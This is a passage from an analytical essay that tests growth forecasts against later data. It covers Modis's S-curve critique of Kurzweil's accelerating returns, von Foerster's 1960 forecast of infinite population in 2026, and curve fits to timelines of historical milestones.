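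He then looked at real cases. US oil slightly lowered the bottom of the range, because he put its knee in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses and production was at 7 percent of its final total. He concluded that the ceiling of a visible trend is about 7 to 14 times its present level, which he considered too little to cause alarm.

Only the minimum of 7 follows from the shape of the curve, because a trend that still looks exponential could be at 13 percent of its ceiling or at a thousandth of a percent. The maximum of 14 depends on the comparison with seedlings, which Modis's own figures for microchips contradict. He wrote that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every two years since the early 1970s and would grow less than eightfold from its level at the time of writing. By those figures, chips in 1992 had reached only about 0.01 percent of the ceiling,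 but personal computers had already changed office work.

The estimate of remaining growth has also changed. In 2006 Modis put the knee between 3 and 28 percent of the ceiling, which left room for growth by a factor of 30, and he rounded this up to "less than 100". *There Will Be No Singularity*, a conference abstract, gives a remaining factor of between 7 and 10.

The choice of starting date matters far more than any of these changes. The 2006 review treats 2045 as the final knee and allows up to hundredfold growth after it, while the 2012 chapter counts from the present. If computing power doubled every year, by 2045 it would be more than eight billion times its 2012 level. Someone who places the knee late enough can accept Modis's rule and still expect everything Kurzweil predicts.

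### Stacked S-curves

Kurzweil's law already allows for each method of computing to level off before another takes over. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then moved to transistors and later to integrated circuits. In his reply, printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complained that his book makes the same point about S-curves in almost the same language. In an earlier piece for Edge, he wrote that a successor tends to appear because the pressure to find one grows as the limits of the current method become apparent.

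Modis answered that a series of small S-curves lies inside a larger one, which also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves, but both processes had a limit.

Simple arithmetic shows what they disagree about. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years. If each one improves performance tenfold, five of them produce a 100,000-fold gain, and the total grows exponentially. But if each gain is only the square root of the one before, the factors are 10, 3.2, 1.8, 1.3 and so on. Five technologies then produce about an 87-fold gain, and the total never exceeds 100-fold, however many more arrive. The first technology is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which series we are in.

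Modis thought that the time between new products could be used to tell an exponential from an S-curve. In his model, product life cycles lengthen until the enclosing S-curve is half complete and then shorten. When he applied the model to Microsoft Windows, Windows XP had lasted longest before a successor appeared, Vista had lasted 57 percent as long, and Windows 7 seemed likely to last 53 percent as long. He concluded that Windows technology was between 69 and 80 percent exhausted and would stop developing by the late 2020s. But the shortening was temporary. Microsoft released Windows 10 in July 2015 and did not replace it until October 2021, a longer interval than XP's.

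Both men accept that there is an overall ceiling. Kurzweil estimated from the physics of computation that price-performance could still improve by a factor of trillions, about as much as it had since computers began. Progress can also come from sources that a forecaster's curve doesn't track. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. A forecast based only on processor speed would have missed most of that gain, even if it had the ceiling right.

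Vinge, who also replied to Modis, asked how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will reach that level before it levels off. If it does, his singularity could still happen even if progress follows an S-curve.

### Modis's forecasts against the latest figures

Modis's clearest success was his forecast for AIDS. In the late 1980s, many people expected the disease to keep spreading exponentially. He fitted an S-curve to US data up to 1988, and the curve leveled off with AIDS causing 2.3 percent of all deaths. The later figures followed his curve, and growth had essentially stopped by 1995.

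Deaths then fell as treatment improved, and he needed a second curve to describe the decline. KFF's *HIV Deaths and Death Rates per 100,000 Population* lists 4,589 US deaths from HIV in 2024, when NCHS, the government's health statistics center, counted 3,072,039 deaths from all causes. HIV's share of deaths is now about 0.15 percent, a fifteenth of his ceiling. He was right about the peak, but anyone who had planned for a permanent plateau would have been badly wrong.

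Modis's forecast of internet use was too low. He thought use had already reached its ceiling of 72 percent of the population in the United States, would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union, and would go from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in the rest of the world over ten years. According to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), a UN agency, 76 percent of people worldwide and 93 percent of people in high-income countries now use the internet. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gives figures of between 88 and 93 percent for Europe, the Americas and the former Soviet states of the CIS.

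Outside the United States and the European Union, at least about 73 percent of people are online, more than twice Modis's ceiling. This minimum assumes that the 6.3 billion people online worldwide include all of the roughly 800 million people in those two regions. Even in low-income countries, the least connected group, 32 percent of people are online, just below his ceiling.

He did expect a second wave of internet growth after a decade or so of slow growth, but that doesn't explain the forecast's error. ITU's total has lately risen by about a quarter of a billion people a year, so most of the excess over his forecast had accumulated before his ten years ended in 2022. Attributing the error to a new S-curve, perhaps for cheap smartphones, would also concede Kurzweil's argument about stacked curves.

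For transistors, Modis forced his S-curve to level off by the late 2020s, after further growth by a factor of less than eight. His newest data point was Poulson, an Intel processor with about 3 billion transistors, so even a full factor of eight would have meant a ceiling of around 25 billion. Apple's M3 Ultra, a personal-computer processor from 2025, has 184 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon, or 92 billion on each, more than three times that ceiling. Growth has slowed, however, with the count doubling about every 2.7 years instead of every two between Poulson and one half of the M3 Ultra. The count may still level off by the late 2020s, as Modis assumed, though well above his ceiling.

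Modis's forecast for US economic growth is harder to judge. He found that an S-curve fitted the history of real gross domestic product (GDP) about three times better than an exponential by chi-square, and he expected growth to slow progressively from 2013, near the curve's midpoint. If growth was 2 percent a year at the midpoint, it would be about 1.5 percent by now on his curve.

The economy instead grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) gives the average since 1947 as 3.1 percent, and the three quarters before the latest one were weaker. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows quarterly rates ranging from 0.1 to 4.3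 percent since the start of 2025. Swings that large could easily hide a decline of half a point over thirteen years. The recent quarters show no steady slowdown, but they are too few to rule one out.

Kurzweil would object that none of this tests his theory. In his reply, he said that AIDS and GDP are not information technologies, that the number of people doing anything will obviously saturate, and that transistor counts describe only one method of computing. He considers calculations per second per constant dollar the proper measure. That is a fair defense of his own forecasts, although his book does include charts of internet growth and US GDP. The scores are better evidence about Modis's method, which did well once and set the ceiling too low twice. Its forecast for the economy is still undecided.

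### Why early ceilings are unreliable

Early in an S-curve, the formula reduces to the exponential Ke^(b(t − m)). Early data are enough to estimate the growth rate and the starting level, but the starting level depends on both the ceiling, K, and the midpoint, m. Multiplying the ceiling by ten and moving the midpoint later by 3.3 doubling times leaves the early curve unchanged, so it is impossible to tell a low ceiling reached soon from a high ceiling reached later until the curve begins to bend.

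The logistic curve in the opening section's table starts at 1, reaches 2 in year 10 and levels off at 10. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 can also start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10. In year 5 the first curve is at 1.43 and the second at 1.42, but by year 100 the first is at about 10 and the second at about 92.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Modis and Alain Debecker made about 35,000 fits to simulated data. They found that the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one nine times out of ten if each data point is accurate to within 10 percent and the data cover at least half of the S-curve, which leaves room for at most about one more doubling.

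Estimates made earlier in a curve are much less accurate. For one curve that was only 23 percent complete, Modis put the error at up to 75 percent, so the true ceiling could be anywhere from a quarter of his estimate to 1.75 times it. Even this range assumes the forecaster has chosen the right stretch of history. Modis's S-curves for world population level off at about 9 billion if the data start in 1900 and at 1.75 trillion if they start at the time of Christ.

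Real data are also less reliable than simulated data. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) wrote that when he returned to the US AIDS figures after ten years, some had been restated by as much as 80 percent. But even perfect data can leave a range of possible futures. Physics World's *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread* describes a team that found this when they generated such data from an epidemic model and fitted the same model to them.

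Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis warned that every fitting program sets the ceiling as early and as low as its constraints allow. To compensate, he made several fits to each set of data and kept the one with the highest ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 percent too low after ten years. That was within the expected error, but his ceilings for the internet and transistors were too low by much larger margins. This bias may therefore be one reason an S-curve fit shows a trend about to level off.

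### From the shape of a curve to a date

Modis is right that exponentials in a finite world come to an end, and Kurzweil accepts this for each technology. No trend, however long or smooth, is therefore guaranteed to continue. But growth need not end as a neat S-curve. It can also stop suddenly, reverse as AIDS deaths did, or pause and then resume.

A critic also can't infer when growth will stop from the fact that it must. Predicting that a trend will level off by 2030 requires evidence just as much as predicting that it will continue to 2045. That evidence usually comes from outside the curve. For example, internet use could not exceed 100 percent of the population, and a forecaster who ignored the S-curves and assumed that rich countries would approach that limit would have easily beaten Modis. For microchips, the rising amount of research needed for each doubling is better evidence of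 a future slowdown than the shape of the curve.

The logistic formula also shows how fast the error grows when a forecaster mistakes an S-curve for an exponential. Suppose a quantity has reached 13 percent of its ceiling but still looks exponential, and the forecaster extends it at its original doubling time of two years. After two years the forecast is 13 percent too high, an error small enough that many plans could still work. It is almost twice the true value after six years and 134 times the true value after twenty.

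## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in 2026

In *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal Science, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A hyperbola reaches infinity on a particular date, whereas an exponential extended too far only gives a number that is too large. This date, the best-known of its kind, has now passed. A month before it, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

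Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois who worked on cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. He forecast population growth, but his explanation for it was largely technological, and later writers have used the same explanation for why technology sped up. His forecast included an equation, a margin of error and a proposed cause, so we can check each against the 66 years of data since.

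### Why more people might mean faster growth

The paper starts with a population N in which birth and death rates never change. It grows by a constant percentage:

dN/dt = aN,

where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists usually assume that a falls as the population rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. This assumption produces the logistic curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

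Von Foerster and colleagues thought people were different because they communicate. Animals that can't communicate have to compete with one another, but people can form coalitions. In the language of game theory, a population that cooperates closely enough becomes a single player whose opponent is nature. A bigger coalition may be better at growing food and dealing with hazards, so the paper makes a rise with population instead of falling:

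a = a₀N^(1/k).

Putting this into the first equation and solving it gives

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where t₀ is the date on which N becomes infinite and K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k. If k is 1, this is the simple hyperbola from the opening section.

The paper has little direct evidence for the coalitions and relies mainly on the fit of its curve. It mentions the growth of cities and of mass communication, but it uses population as a proxy for cooperation and technology and measures neither directly.

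### How the fit produced a date

The three authors collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best-fitting curve was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

and the estimates typically differed from it by about 7 percent. They put the error on the date at 5.5 years either way, so infinity could arrive at any time from 2021 to 2032.

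The choice of November 13 was a joke. A date of 2026.87, rounded to two decimals, covers about four days in mid-November, including von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explained this to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and pointed out that the original paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years.

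The doubling time follows from the formula. Let τ be the time left until t₀. The population has doubled when τ^k has fallen by half, which happens when τ has shrunk to 2^(−1/k) of its earlier value. The doubling time is therefore

(1 − 2^(−1/k))τ,

or about 0.503τ when k is 0.99. Each doubling uses up about half of the remaining time. (The paper prints 0.445 instead of 0.503, which doesn't follow from its own general equation and is presumably a slip.) The next doubling would have taken 34 years from 1960, five and a half years from 2016, and about five months from the start of 2026.

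The authors wrote as if they were confident about the date. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the population figures available in their own times. The 1960 prediction required extending the data by "only 4 percent", so the authors thought it was accurate to within about ten years.

The 4 percent figure is correct when measured in years, but it makes the extrapolation look much safer than it was. According to the formula, world population doubled just under five times between the year 0 and 1958, and would double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

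The stated error is also too small, because it measures only the scatter around the formula and assumes that the formula has the right form. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the model, notes that an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fit reasonably well. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes an earlier analysis by Johansen and Sornette, who tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. All three gave decent fits, with exponents between 0.88 and 1.14. So even if hyperbolic growth had continued, nobody could have determined the decade of the singularity from the historical record.

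### The formula against the actual population

The table compares the formula with rounded UN estimates, in billions. The last two columns give average yearly growth over the previous ten years, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth on formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
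| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

For three decades the formula predicted population well, erring on the low side. *Papers on World Population*, a list of the later debate by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, includes his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead in 1994. Small differences between population estimates are enough to explain the disagreement. By 2020 the formula gave a figure more than three times the actual population.

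The growth columns show that the formula began to fail much earlier. Hyperbolic growth requires a rising percentage growth rate, but the world's rate stopped rising almost as soon as the paper appeared. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the peak in the 1960s. Population grew faster than the formula predicted in that decade, about as fast in the 1970s, and more slowly ever since. The lead it had built up by 1980 took more than ten years to disappear, and until then the totals still looked right. Someone who checked only the totals in 1990 would have seen thirty years of successful predictions, although the acceleration had ended about twenty years earlier.

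The forecast is wrong even allowing for the margin of error on its date. With doomsday moved to 2032, the end of the stated range, and the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the actual population.

The last stretch of the curve was biologically impossible. If half the population were female, every female of any age had one baby a year, and nobody died, the population would grow by 50 percent a year. From late 2024 the formula required faster growth than that. Von Foerster knew that the curve had to break somewhere, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that he didn't expect infinitely many people. But the curve broke about half a century before biology would have forced it to.

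### Smaller families

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for the possibility that "people might choose to have fewer children". In the equation, the gap between births and deaths depends only on population size, not on what parents want, what children cost or whether women can get contraception.

Demographers call the missing process the demographic transition, the change from short lives and large families to long lives and small families. Death rates usually fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve. Birth rates stay high for some decades, so the population grows quickly. Then birth rates fall too, and growth slows. The UN demographer John Wilmoth, quoted in AM 920 The Answer's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*, says all populations are following a similar path and differ mainly in the stage they have reached.

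In 1960 much of the world was in the stage of fast population growth. The paper correctly noted that the gap between birth and death rates was widening. Its formula treated the widening as part of a two-thousand-year trend, but much of it was temporary and occurred because death rates fell before birth rates did.

Women now have 2.3 children on average, compared with 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the number that keeps a population constant in the long run. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and co-author Patrick Norrick estimate that modern life has made it cheap to have no children and more expensive to have a third. Fernández-Villaverde adds in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026) that the decline in fertility has been concentrated in low- and middle-income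 countries.

The usual argument for an S-curve would not have predicted this either. In the logistic equation, growth slows because crowding makes life harder, but birth rates fell while most people were becoming richer and better fed. A critic who said in 1960 that population growth couldn't go on forever would have been right, but probably wrong about why and when growth would slow.

Demographers, who do model births and deaths separately, still expect growth for some time. *Growing or shrinking?* (Foxen, 2024) reports the UN's projection of a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. These forecasts can also change a lot in a few years. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent ten years earlier.

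Von Foerster wanted people to prevent the outcome he predicted. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds temperature. It would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, perhaps by taxing larger families. The world's birth rate has since fallen by about half. Some governments used pressure or force, most notoriously China's, but birth rates also fell in many countries that used neither. Population is still growing because people live longer and because the large generations born earlier have had children.

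Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek and meant to get people to act. He thinks its larger point was that past data can't predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. If so, von Foerster would have agreed with today's critics of extrapolation. This reading fits the paper's closing proposal for a peoplo-stat better than it fits the passage just before, where von Foerster and his coauthors conclude "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep up with population for at least three more generations. The forecast's failure is evidence against the curve whether or not they believed in it.

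### A second curve, with a peak in 2030

Yakovenko tested the hyperbola on modern population estimates going back to 10,000 BCE by plotting 1/N, where N is the population. On this plot, a hyperbola with an exponent of 1 becomes a straight line that slopes down and crosses zero on the date of the singularity, so any departure from hyperbolic growth is easy to see.

He found the straight, steep line only between about 1700 and 2000. It points to 2030, close to the 2026 date forecast in 1960. Before 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially and took almost two thousand years to double. Growth then accelerated gently until around 1700, when its speed roughly quadrupled. He attributes that change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

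The 1960 curve fits the distant past much less well than it once seemed to. It gives about 95 million people for the year 1, while Yakovenko's curve for the period before 1700 gives about 190 million. All population figures for the ancient world are rough, and 24 estimates are little evidence for a single law covering two thousand years.

After 2000, 1/N bends away from the line and stays above zero. Yakovenko described the bend with a formula that physicists use for two energy levels that approach each other without crossing. The formula replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall as steep as the rise, to 5.8 billion by 2062.

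This forecast already looks too low. DeGeurin's figure of 8.3 billion exceeds the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion, four years before the predicted peak. Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower than the UN's, but they showed 8.06 billion people in 2023 and, at recent growth of about 70 million a year, should also have passed 8.23 billion by now. He may still be right that the population will peak sooner than the UN projects. But his formula has the same problem that ruined the 1960 forecast. It has no term for births, and its shape guarantees a peak, just as the earlier curve guaranteed infinite growth. He chose that shape because it fits the bend and avoids infinity.

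### What one failure can show

The 1960 forecast is a single, memorable case, so it doesn't show how often fitted curves fail. Shendruk compiled about 280 dated predictions of doomsday, but most of them are religious and aren't evidence about curve fitting either.

By 1990, the doomsday equation fit a long record to within a few percent, had a plausible cause behind it and had made decades of good predictions. Twenty years later, it was badly wrong. This single case refutes the general rule, which many people would accept, that a formula meeting those conditions can be trusted. Anyone who relies on a smooth historical trend in technology needs some further reason to think that whatever drives it will keep operating.

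It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the acceleration was never real. There is good reason to think that more people produced more ideas, and that more ideas fed more people. Yakovenko writes this loop as a pair of equations. In a simplified form, let r be the growth rate of the population, which depends on accumulated knowledge and technology. Then

dN/dt = rN and dr/dt = rN/C,

where C is a constant. The second equation means that knowledge grows faster when there is more of it to build on and when there are more people to add to it. Since rN is also the growth in population, each additional person raises r by the same amount, 1/C. The growth rate therefore rises in step with the population, and the result is hyperbolic growth.

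The economist Michael Kremer worked out a fuller version of the theory in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that for most of history people had as many children as the food supply allowed, so better technology increased the population rather than incomes. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large makes twice as many discoveries. Kremer found that the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size until recent times.

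He also had evidence that didn't depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas separated several populations at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The theory predicts this pattern, but there are very few cases, and differences in crops, animals and climate could explain much of it.

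In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a related model to twelve thousand years of world economic output. Because the model included random shocks, it gave a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. Roodman didn't believe output would become infinite, and recent growth had been slower than his model predicted. He took the result as a sign that the economy may be less stable than a century of fairly steady growth suggests.

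Fertility decline broke the loop because richer people no longer have more children, though people still have ideas and ideas still make them richer. The world economy's doubling time seems to have shortened for most of recorded history, though the data are poor, and it stopped shortening at about the time population growth peaked. On this account, the decline in fertility prevented both the demographic singularity and the economic one that the old trend pointed to.

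Paul Christiano, who disagreed with Felten about faster-than-exponential growth, is among those who have argued that AI could make growth accelerate again. A richer society that doesn't raise more children can still build more computers. If those computers can do the work of researchers, more wealth would again lead to more ideas, which would create more wealth. Computers can also be copied far faster than children grow up. This feedback loop wouldn't depend on richer societies raising more children, the link that broke in the 1960s, so the failure of von Foerster's forecast wouldn't be evidence against it.

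This is the best reply to anyone who treats 13 November 2026 as proof that runaway growth can't happen, but it depends on facts about machines that can't be learned from the population record. Machines would have to do enough of the research that human work no longer slowed the rest. The difficulty of finding new ideas might also grow faster than the number of artificial researchers, and chips or electricity could become the new limit. People can now measure whether AI research has begun to form such a loop.

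The reply also creates a problem for those who extrapolate. If the old acceleration depended on people having more children whenever they could feed them, it was not a law of technology, and the centuries before 1960 can't be used to date the next acceleration. A forecaster could accept everything Kremer wrote about the past and still not know whether a feedback loop made of machines would transform the economy in five years or fifty, or would never get going.

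## Timelines of historical milestones

There is no unit for technological progress as a whole, so writers who want to show that history speeds up list turning points instead. They start with the first life, or the taming of fire, end with the internet, and measure the time between each event and the next.

Kurzweil printed the best-known chart of this kind, "Countdown to Singularity", in *The Singularity Is Near*. According to his source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, the horizontal axis gives the age of each event and the vertical axis gives the time from that event to the next. In one version both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the number of years by ten, and the points fall close to a straight line. Events billions of years ago are hundreds of millions of years apart, while recent ones are decades apart.

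Another chart in the book uses dates that Modis, the S-curve forecaster, had collected for a paper that reached the opposite conclusion. Modis once thought he was the first to discover the pattern. When he learned that it already had followers, he kept his distance from them and tried to be more scientific, though the BBC's *Horizon* program found even his papers "too speculative".

### Complexity from the gaps between events

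Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session, and critics objected that the selection could be biased. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) therefore collected twelve lists from other sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Encyclopedia Britannica and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and added one of his own. The thirteen lists contained 302 dates, which he grouped into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

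He then defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all 28 were equally important. If I is that shared importance and ΔT is the gap to the next milestone, the added complexity is

ΔC = I/ΔT.

The shorter the gap after an event, the more complexity the event must have added.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) repeated the exercise with 14 human milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023. The table uses his dates for the main events and sets I to 1.

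| Milestone | Year | Years to next | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1513 | 287 | 0.003 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 | 0.010 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 | 0.022 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 0.022 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| AI | 2023 | not yet known | not yet known |

The 1949 milestone scores 1/46, or 0.022, because the next milestone, the internet, came 46 years later in 1995. The internet scores 1/28, or 0.036, because Modis dates the next milestone, AI, to 2023. He had earlier expected that milestone in 2033, which would have given the internet 1/38, or 0.026. His decision that AI had arrived ten years early raised the internet's score by more than a third, although nothing about the internet had changed.

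Modis can calculate how much complexity AI adds only once the next milestone arrives. He forecasts that AI will add slightly more than the internet did, but in his formula this means only that the next milestone will come less than 28 years after 2023, and the forecast uses no information about what AI can do.

To make forecasts, he fits the scores to the slope of an S-curve, a bell shape that rises, peaks and falls:

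ΔC = Kb/[(1 + e^(−b(n − m)))(1 + e^(b(n − m)))].

Here n is the milestone number, K is the total complexity ever added, b is the growth rate and m is the position of the peak. The fit puts m at about 13.7, just before the AI milestone, but none of the known scores has fallen. The gaps between milestones have shrunk less regularly since 1903, which is some evidence of a slowdown. The decline after the peak comes from the shape of the curve he chose.

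Modis says that the last six milestones largely determine the fit, because the earlier scores are close to zero. Between the two studies he moved the domestication of fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years before 2000, which made hardly any difference. The fit's three unknown numbers therefore depend mostly on the five gaps between recent milestones, and a single recent event can change them a great deal.

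| Change to the list | Gaps from 1949 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46, 28 | 0.022, 0.036 |
| Add Facebook (2004) | 46, 9, 19 | 0.022, 0.111, 0.053 |
| Drop the internet | 74 | 0.014 |
| Drop AI | 46, at least 31 | 0.022, at most 0.032 |

If Facebook is added to the list of milestones, the highest score triples and complexity has already halved since then. Without the internet on the list, complexity peaked with modern physics and has been lower since 1949.

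The assumption of equal importance matters just as much. Modis defends it by arguing that the differences in importance among the very greatest events are small relative to their overall importance. That may be roughly true, but he has no separate measure of importance to check it with. If AI is as important as the other milestones, his curve puts the next milestone around 2050. The date moves to around 2078 if AI is twice as important, and to around 2037 if it is half as important.

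### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

In *the singularity*, a post for the Washington Monthly, Kevin Drum (2005) noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should now arrive about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that extending a log-log plot this way is invalid. A logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so the chart cannot show the present or the future.

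The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev analyzed the same dates with a formula that does allow forecasts. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) replaced the gap between events with its inverse, the number of milestones per year, and fitted

rate = C/(t* − t),

where t is the year and t* is the year in which the rate becomes infinite. For the Modis dates that Kurzweil had used, he found a C of about 2.05 and a singularity in 2029. For a separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov, he found a C of about 1.89 and a singularity in 2027. R² was about 0.999 in both cases. He pointed out that the curve is a hyperbola, not the exponential that Kurzweil calls it, and that Kurzweil had drawn a hyperbola a few pages after his own chart without noticing the resemblance.

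A close fit of this kind is easy to get. If someone lists events from 4 billion years ago, 2 billion, 1 billion and so on, each half as old as the one before, the gap after each event is half its age, so the rate of events is 2 divided by the age. That rate follows a perfect hyperbola with a C of 2 and a singularity at the present, whatever the events are.

Modis's list comes close to this recipe. Each of his first 26 canonical milestones is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next one, so each gap is between a third and three quarters of the event's age. Relative to the line, those gaps can differ by a factor of about two, which is hardly visible on axes that cover ten powers of ten.

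Modis's method also encourages roughly even spacing on a logarithmic scale, because it puts one milestone in each time bin and the bins get longer toward the past by a constant factor. To combine the lists, he sorted the dates into these bins, which he chose so that each held one cluster of events. Modis says the clusters suggested the bins, and the clustering may be real, but the procedure would produce much the same spacing from dates with no clusters.

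*Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2023) later provided a good test of how much such fits prove. It applied the formula to the early universe, measuring time forward from the Big Bang. The rate of change fell (C = 0.549), and the fit was even better than before (R² = 0.999996).

Most of that fit follows arithmetically from how the comparison is set up. Korotayev compares the midpoint of each epoch with one divided by its length, and the product of the two is about 0.5 for any epoch that ends many times later than it begins. The quark epoch, for example, runs from a trillionth of a second to ten millionths of a second after the Big Bang. Its start is negligible beside its end, so its midpoint is about half its length. The universe did change very quickly at first, but the near-perfect R² adds almost no evidence for that.

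On a chart of milestones in human history, the points would fall on a line if milestones arrived at a hyperbolic rate, but also if people chose events spread evenly across the powers of ten, so the chart can't show which happened.

### Memory and selection

People have good reason to choose events this way, since an author with 25 entries to cover the history of the universe can't use 20 of them on bacteria. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, a 2006 blog post, argued that the pattern arises automatically when list makers fix their timelines to the present day. They remember the last century in finer detail than the twelfth, and the twelfth in finer detail than the Stone Age.

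The same blogger also suggested that breakthroughs over the last two thousand years came at a constant rate of about two per century per billion people. On this view, history sped up because the population grew, as in Kremer's theory, and not because each breakthrough made the next one easier. At that rate, today's 8.3 billion people should produce a breakthrough about every six years. Modis counts only one since 1995, so either the rule is wrong or he and the blogger define breakthroughs very differently.

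Modis himself raised the problem of memory in 2012, when he asked whether the acceleration might be only a matter of perception. He did so over what he calls the "vehement objections" of his editor. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people in a thousand years would know what Facebook or the internet was.

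By 2025 Modis was less worried. He argued that people are likely to remember the most important events, and that the period that determines his fit, from the Renaissance onward, is too short for them to have forgotten any. He also thought it unlikely that recent milestones had gone unrecognized.

This addresses the worry about lost events fairly well, at least for the last five centuries, but not the worry that people count recent events as milestones too quickly. If historians in 2500 decide that the transistor, the internet and AI were stages of one computer revolution, several short gaps between milestones will become one long gap. Modis already groups older events this way. His 1903 milestone combines electricity, the telephone, cars, aircraft, Einstein and the First World War.

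He once doubted that Facebook was a milestone, but he now lists social media alongside AI and big data in the milestone dated 2023. That grouping may be sensible, but his papers give no rule by which anyone could have placed Facebook there in advance.

### Do independent lists agree?

Defenders reply that authors working separately have reached the same result. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about these timelines, including their choice of events and dates, until he compared Modis's list with Panov's. The two didn't know of each other's work, and the bibliographies he compared had no source in common. Modis used Western works in English, while most of Panov's sources were Russian works, and many of the rest were translations. Korotayev thought such close agreement pointed to a real law of evolution on Earth.

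Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match, so the lists are not copies. But this is weaker support for a law than it seems. If authors can choose different events and still get the same line, the line may depend more on how people space their lists than on the events.

The lists are much more alike for recent history, which determines the date of the singularity. Panov has eight events from the invention of farming onward, and all eight have a counterpart in Modis's list: farming, the first cities and writing, the age of Buddha, the fall of Rome, the Renaissance, the industrial revolution, the technologies of about 1950 and the global information networks of the 1990s. Modis's list adds only modern physics. These are standard chapters in both Western and Russian schoolbooks, so two authors could easily agree on them without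 sharing a source.

Modis's thirteen lists, one of which is his own, are not fully independent. He assigned many of the exact dates himself, including all of Boyer's, and admits that the other lists influenced his. Several lists end with early humans or before, and only four of the twelve besides his own name any event from the last thousand years. He included his list partly because the others neglected the twentieth century. Sagan's covers it with a single entry dated to the present, so the milestones at 50 and 5 years before 2000 come only from Modis's list.

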